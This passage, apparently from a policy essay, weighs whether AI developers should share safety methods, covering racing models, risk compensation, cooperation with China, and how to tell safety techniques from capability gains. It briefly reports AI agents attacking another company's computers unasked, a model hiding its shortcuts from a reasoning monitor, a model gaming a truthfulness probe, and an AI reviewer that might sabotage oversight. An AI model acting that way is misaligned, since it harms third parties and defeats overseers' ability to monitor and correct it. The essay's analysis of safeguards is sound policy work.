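The figure rises from 27 to 80 per cent if the second team has to share its method, but falls from 100 to 80 if the leader has to share, because the second team becomes a closer threat. If sharing also cut the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1, for instance because the teams' engineers learned other things from each other, the figure when both teams have the method would fall from 80 to 40 per cent.

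Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, which is another possible drawback of exchanging engineers. But in their model, only one team wins, and the losing teams' AIs can do no harm. Several companies already sell powerful models, so a weak safeguard at any of them can matter.

In later models by Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and colleagues, developers trade safety against performance, so they may respond to a better safety method by building more powerful systems. A simple example shows when the extra power would cancel the method's benefit. Developers A and B each have a system with a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A invents a method that halves the risk of any system, and must decide whether to share it. The last column assumes the two risks are independent.

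| Situation | Risk from A | Risk from B | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the method | 1% | 2% | 3.0% |
| A shares it, and both keep the same systems | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| A shares it, and both build systems 1.5 times as risky | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| A shares it, and both build systems twice as risky | 2% | 2% | 4.0% |

Sharing helps if both developers respond by building systems less than 1.5 times as risky as before, and does harm if they go further. If only B responds, its system can become twice as risky before the benefit disappears. If the method removed 90 per cent of the risk instead of half, both systems would have to become 5.5 times as risky to cancel the benefit.

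How developers respond depends on what limits them. A better filter won't let a company short of chips build a much more powerful system, but a company that is delaying a model until it is safe enough will go ahead sooner if it gets a better safety method. Anthropic put off training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve alignment, so a rival's alignment method might have shortened that delay. If each developer in the example would accept a 2 per cent risk, both would use the whole improvement to build more powerful systems, as in the last row.

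The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to car safety rules in this way, taking more risks in safer cars and cancelling the rules' benefit. Later studies generally found a smaller effect. AI companies may respond more strongly than drivers, because a more powerful model can bring in billions of dollars. A government that forces developers to share a safety method could limit this response by also setting a maximum risk for the finished system, below the level that companies would otherwise accept.

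### Sharing safety work with China

The United States would gain if Chinese developers avoided dangerous mistakes, but would not want to help them build more powerful models. Warnings such as Google's are the easiest to share, and Chinese engineers can already read that one.

Incident reports are also useful even when they don't reveal how a model works. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. If agents like these attacked a Chinese power company, a quick call from U.S. officials could help convince the Chinese government that the attack was an accident, and the officials would not need to explain how OpenAI had trained the agents.

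Filters would often do less good in China. Many leading Chinese models are available to download, and *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that a developer's external filters cannot control a model on somebody else's computer. Users can also cheaply undo a downloaded model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Chinese developers might benefit more from advice on keeping dangerous biology out of the training data. Tests for dangerous knowledge need more care, because the questions and answers could teach someone to make a weapon. The two countries could agree on how to run and score such tests and each write its own questions.

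In September, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through an international standards body, would be harder. A limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves would be harder still.

The governments began with more modest steps in 2026. Axios reported that after a September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said AI should remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military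 decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Neither government announced an exchange of safety methods. The incident channel is easier to start with because, unlike the later locks on nuclear weapons, it does not require either side to show the other how its technology works.

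## Telling a safety method from a capability advance

A law that made developers share safety methods and keep capability advances secret would need a way to tell them apart. Measuring what a technique does to a model is more reliable than going by the researchers' purpose. OpenAI's alignment team worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models follow people's intentions, but the method also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. And companies have presented gains in general ability as progress on safety.

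### The harm question and the capability question

Two separate questions can be asked of any technique:

- **Harm:** how much less harm does a system cause, or help people cause, once its developer adopts the technique?
- **Capability:** how much more can a system do for a given amount of computing power?

A tester can measure a technique's effects on safety and capability by comparing the same model with and without it. For example, a filter is a safety method if it cuts the share of dangerous requests that get a useful answer from 20 per cent to 2 per cent while the model's coding score stays the same. A new training recipe that leaves that share at 20 per cent but reaches the same coding score with half the chips is a capability advance. Many techniques affect both safety and capability, so a law would have to set a threshold for each.

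The table places five real techniques, with the training recipe added to fill the last box.

| | Adds little capability | Adds a lot of capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduces harm a lot** | Filters against misuse; removal of hazardous training data; interpretability, when it produces misuse detectors | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| **Reduces harm little by itself** | Tests for dangerous capabilities | A recipe that halves the computing power needed for training |

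### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3, with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
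3. The first model answered new requests, and a training algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the method to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Applying the method to the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The method also reduced some harms. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, models trained with it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

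Whether the method counts as a capability advance depends on the test. It at first lowered the model's scores on several standard academic tests, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training material back in. A regulator who looked only at those tests would have seen a safety method that slightly reduced capability. But Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the method had helped users more than a hundredfold increase in model size had. A regulator worried about racing should give that result more weight, because useful products bring in the money for larger models.

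The reduction in harm also depends on what the contractors reward. When researchers asked for toxic text, the trained model's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The method made the model better at following instructions, which is dangerous unless the model also learns when to refuse.

Researchers disagree about how much the method sped up AI development. In a 2023 debate under the online essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of investment in AI, and credited the method with most of the product's success. The essay's author, who had worked on the method, replied that training on good sample conversations would have done nearly as well, and that a free, convenient chat window mattered more.

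The two came closer to agreeing once they compared the $10 billion with total AI investment, which the critic put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. The author then accepted the figure as plausible, and guessed that without ChatGPT's release, highly capable AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic thought this money would speed up progress several times more than ordinary AI investment. The author also argued that other people would eventually have developed the method for commercial reasons. These are guesses by well-informed people, which shows how hard it is to answer the capability question even after a product has succeeded.

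### Filters and interpretability

Filters against misuse are much easier to classify. The filters Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that flags only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. It uses a fortieth as much compute as an intermediate design, which used about 50 per cent more than the earlier filters.

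Most of the compute saving comes from checking conversations in two stages. A check that uses little compute screens every conversation, and a more thorough one examines only those that look suspicious. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the filters, and none found one approach that drew answers to all eight dangerous test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The filters don't make the model more capable, and they block a few harmless answers.

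The low-compute check came out of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. As a model processes and generates text, it computes internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful. Running the probe takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes performed about as well as small separate filters and detected different signs of misuse, so the two worked better together.

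Probes of this kind are safety methods, but interpretability as a whole is harder to classify. An engineer who learns why a model fails at algebra could use that knowledge to improve the model's algebra. A probe can also lose its value if developers use it in training. A participant in the debate over human feedback gave the example of a model rewarded for appearing truthful on a probe, which might learn to produce the right activations without becoming more truthful. Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety report describes a similar result from a small training run, in which a model penalised for its written reasoning mentioned fewer of its shortcuts but kept taking them.

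### Hazardous training data and tests

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. A program searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". If a document contained at least two, a small language model classified it as either about a dangerous subject or only about ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second check and discarded every document with at least two listed words, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

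The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on biothreat text. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Their unrelated abilities did not measurably suffer. However, the models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless biology.

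Using a document checker to remove hazardous training data makes a model less capable in one narrow area, so it is a safety method. But a developer could train the same kind of checker to pick out the most instructive text and get a better model from the same chips. Because the software is nearly the same in both cases, a law would have to classify a checker by what it looks for.

O'Brien and colleagues measured their success with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by subject specialists. Its questions cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. A test like this protects people only if a developer acts on the result, by delaying a model or adding a filter, so the table lists tests among the techniques that do little by themselves. Tests are still worth sharing, because without them nobody could tell whether the filters and the data removal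 worked. They can also guide capability research if developers start training their models to score well on them.

### The Safetywashing study

In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether popular safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measured safety. They tested 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score. The score used the single scale along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in results.

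They then ranked the models on each safety benchmark and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. In this table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
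| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | People would like its answers | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers very hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and report its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. They criticised Google DeepMind for presenting one part of a bias test as a safety measure, although scores on that part had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability. GPQA was designed for research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but it works as an ordinary test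 of ability. The negative correlations are just as important, because they show that more capable models were worse in some respects.

The study compared different models, so it cannot show how a particular technique affects a single model. It found that the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy across language models. This makes the score a poor way to compare the calibration of different models, but it can still be useful for comparing two calibration techniques on the same model. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmark.

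Newer work only partly supports this picture. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models differently. The researchers do not conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" can cover several separate problems.

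They also found that models that refused a larger share of harmful requests tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. A technique can therefore look like a safety advance when it has only made the model refuse more often. Anyone answering the harm question should count both kinds of refusal.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Models with more general knowledge completed more tasks but were not consistently safer. Safety also varied by developer among models with similar knowledge, which suggests that it is not simply a by-product of capability.

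The same study shows how easily a single score can mislead. In the R-Judge benchmark, models decide whether an agent's recorded behaviour is safe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks when they tested seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, argues that their designers have overlooked decades of experience in measuring risk in other industries.

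A regulator could classify a technique by comparing the same model with and without it on several tests. This would be slower than using one benchmark but much harder to manipulate. A regulator that relied on a single benchmark would make many mistakes, and developers would soon learn which benchmark to improve.

### Who would decide, and when

A developer could classify its own techniques quickly, because it already has the model and the experimental results. But it has reasons to choose a convenient label. Ren and colleagues describe three: people assume that whatever a well-known safety team produces is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants for safety work.

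A law on sharing and secrecy would give companies new reasons to mislabel their techniques. A company that wanted to keep a good filter to itself could call it a capability advance, because the law would then require secrecy. A company that wanted to publish an efficient training recipe, perhaps to attract researchers, could call it a safety method. The government could reduce both problems by requiring companies to support each label with test results and to have several employees from different departments sign the claim. Scher suggests signed statements like these for checking that companies obey a ban on research, but accepts that they would not stop a skilled cheat.

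An independent review board would have less reason to mislabel a technique. It could review research plans, results before publication, or both. Scher notes that reviewing plans requires predicting what the research will lead to, which is often very hard. Researchers first used human feedback to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. A board that approved those experiments in 2017 could hardly have foreseen that the technique would help produce ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. Boards would need to reconsider their decisions as people found new uses for a technique.

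Reviewing finished results avoids some of the guesswork, but it delays techniques that are ready to use. At the 2012–2023 pace of progress, the computing power needed for a given result falls by about 40 per cent in six months. If the board spent six months deciding that a new filter was safe to share, users of other companies' models would go without it during that time. Scher expects automation to make such reviews much faster than those medical researchers must pass.

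A government agency with staff inside the companies could run the comparison itself, instead of relying on a developer's account. It could also investigate any model that improved for no obvious reason. The agency would need access to a lot of computing power, and it would hold many companies' secrets in one place, which would make it attractive to spies.

Officials would probably lean towards secrecy, as their predecessors did with wartime patents, because they can release a technique later but cannot take back one they wrongly published. It may be most practical for the developer to propose a label, with evidence, and for the agency to accept or reject it by a fixed deadline. If the agency missed the deadline, a technique could go to other developers automatically, provided there was strong evidence that it added little capability.

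All these arrangements become harder as AI systems do more of the research. A system that can design and run experiments on filters can usually do the same for training methods, and a single project may produce both. A board that met monthly could not keep up with a system producing hundreds of results a week. Other AI systems could sort the results first, but Scher warns that people might trick an AI reviewer, or that the reviewer might sabotage the process.

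Governments could instead prevent developers from building systems that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data. But a model that was bad at programming would also be bad at most safety research, so the rule would slow both safety and capability research. A system that can do AI research is itself a mixed technique, so a law would have to deal with the system as well as its discoveries.

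### Sharing part of a technique

For a mixed technique, a government has options between full publication and full secrecy, because developers could share it in several limited ways.

| What the developer shares | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The finished tool but not its design | Competitors send conversations to a filter that the inventor runs | Users cannot inspect the tool or easily adapt it |
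| The technique, with vetted recipients only | Approved laboratories receive the data behind a filter | One recipient can leak it, and small firms may not qualify |
| Test results but not test content | An agency publishes how often a model failed a weapons test | Outsiders cannot judge whether the questions were good |
| Everything, after a delay | A paper appears six months after the discovery | Others go without protection, or rediscover the technique first |

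Sharing a finished tool suits filters best, because they can work alongside any company's model. Handing over the software could still give away a capability. Anthropic built one of its recent filters from its commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5, so a competitor that received the trained filter would also get a version of that model. Anthropic could run the filter as a service instead, but its competitors' customers might not want Anthropic to read their conversations. An independent organisation could run it for everyone. As with the Data Encryption Standard, users would more readily trust a tool with a secret design if outside specialists had checked it.

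A probe is harder to share as a finished tool because it is trained on one model's activations, and another company's model has different ones. That company would need the training method and examples to make its own probe.

Researchers already share some material with vetted recipients. The creators of the WMDP tests do not release one collection of biology documents publicly, but researchers can apply for access. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 of these documents to build the word list for their data filter, then published their code and models. Restricted access to the sensitive material thus led to a tool that many more people could use.

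Publishing only test results keeps dangerous questions from people who might learn from them, and stops developers from training their models on the answers. The results need enough detail to be meaningful. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how many safe cases and how many unsafe cases a model judged correctly, instead of one combined score. These counts would expose a model that called everything unsafe, without revealing the test questions.

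Delayed publication gives developers time to install a defence before attackers can study it. It also preserves the inventor's credit if the paper carries its original date, as the physicists planned for the papers they withheld in 1940. But ideas that can be stated briefly leak easily, and once others are likely to have rediscovered a technique, further delay would only keep it from those who obey the rule.

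Another way to divide a mixed technique may be to share only some of its training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training procedure is the same whether it teaches a model to refuse or to write better code, but the human rankings are different. A developer could share the rankings that teach a model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses and withhold the ones that improve its programming. Competitors that already use the procedure would get most of the safety benefit and very little new capability.
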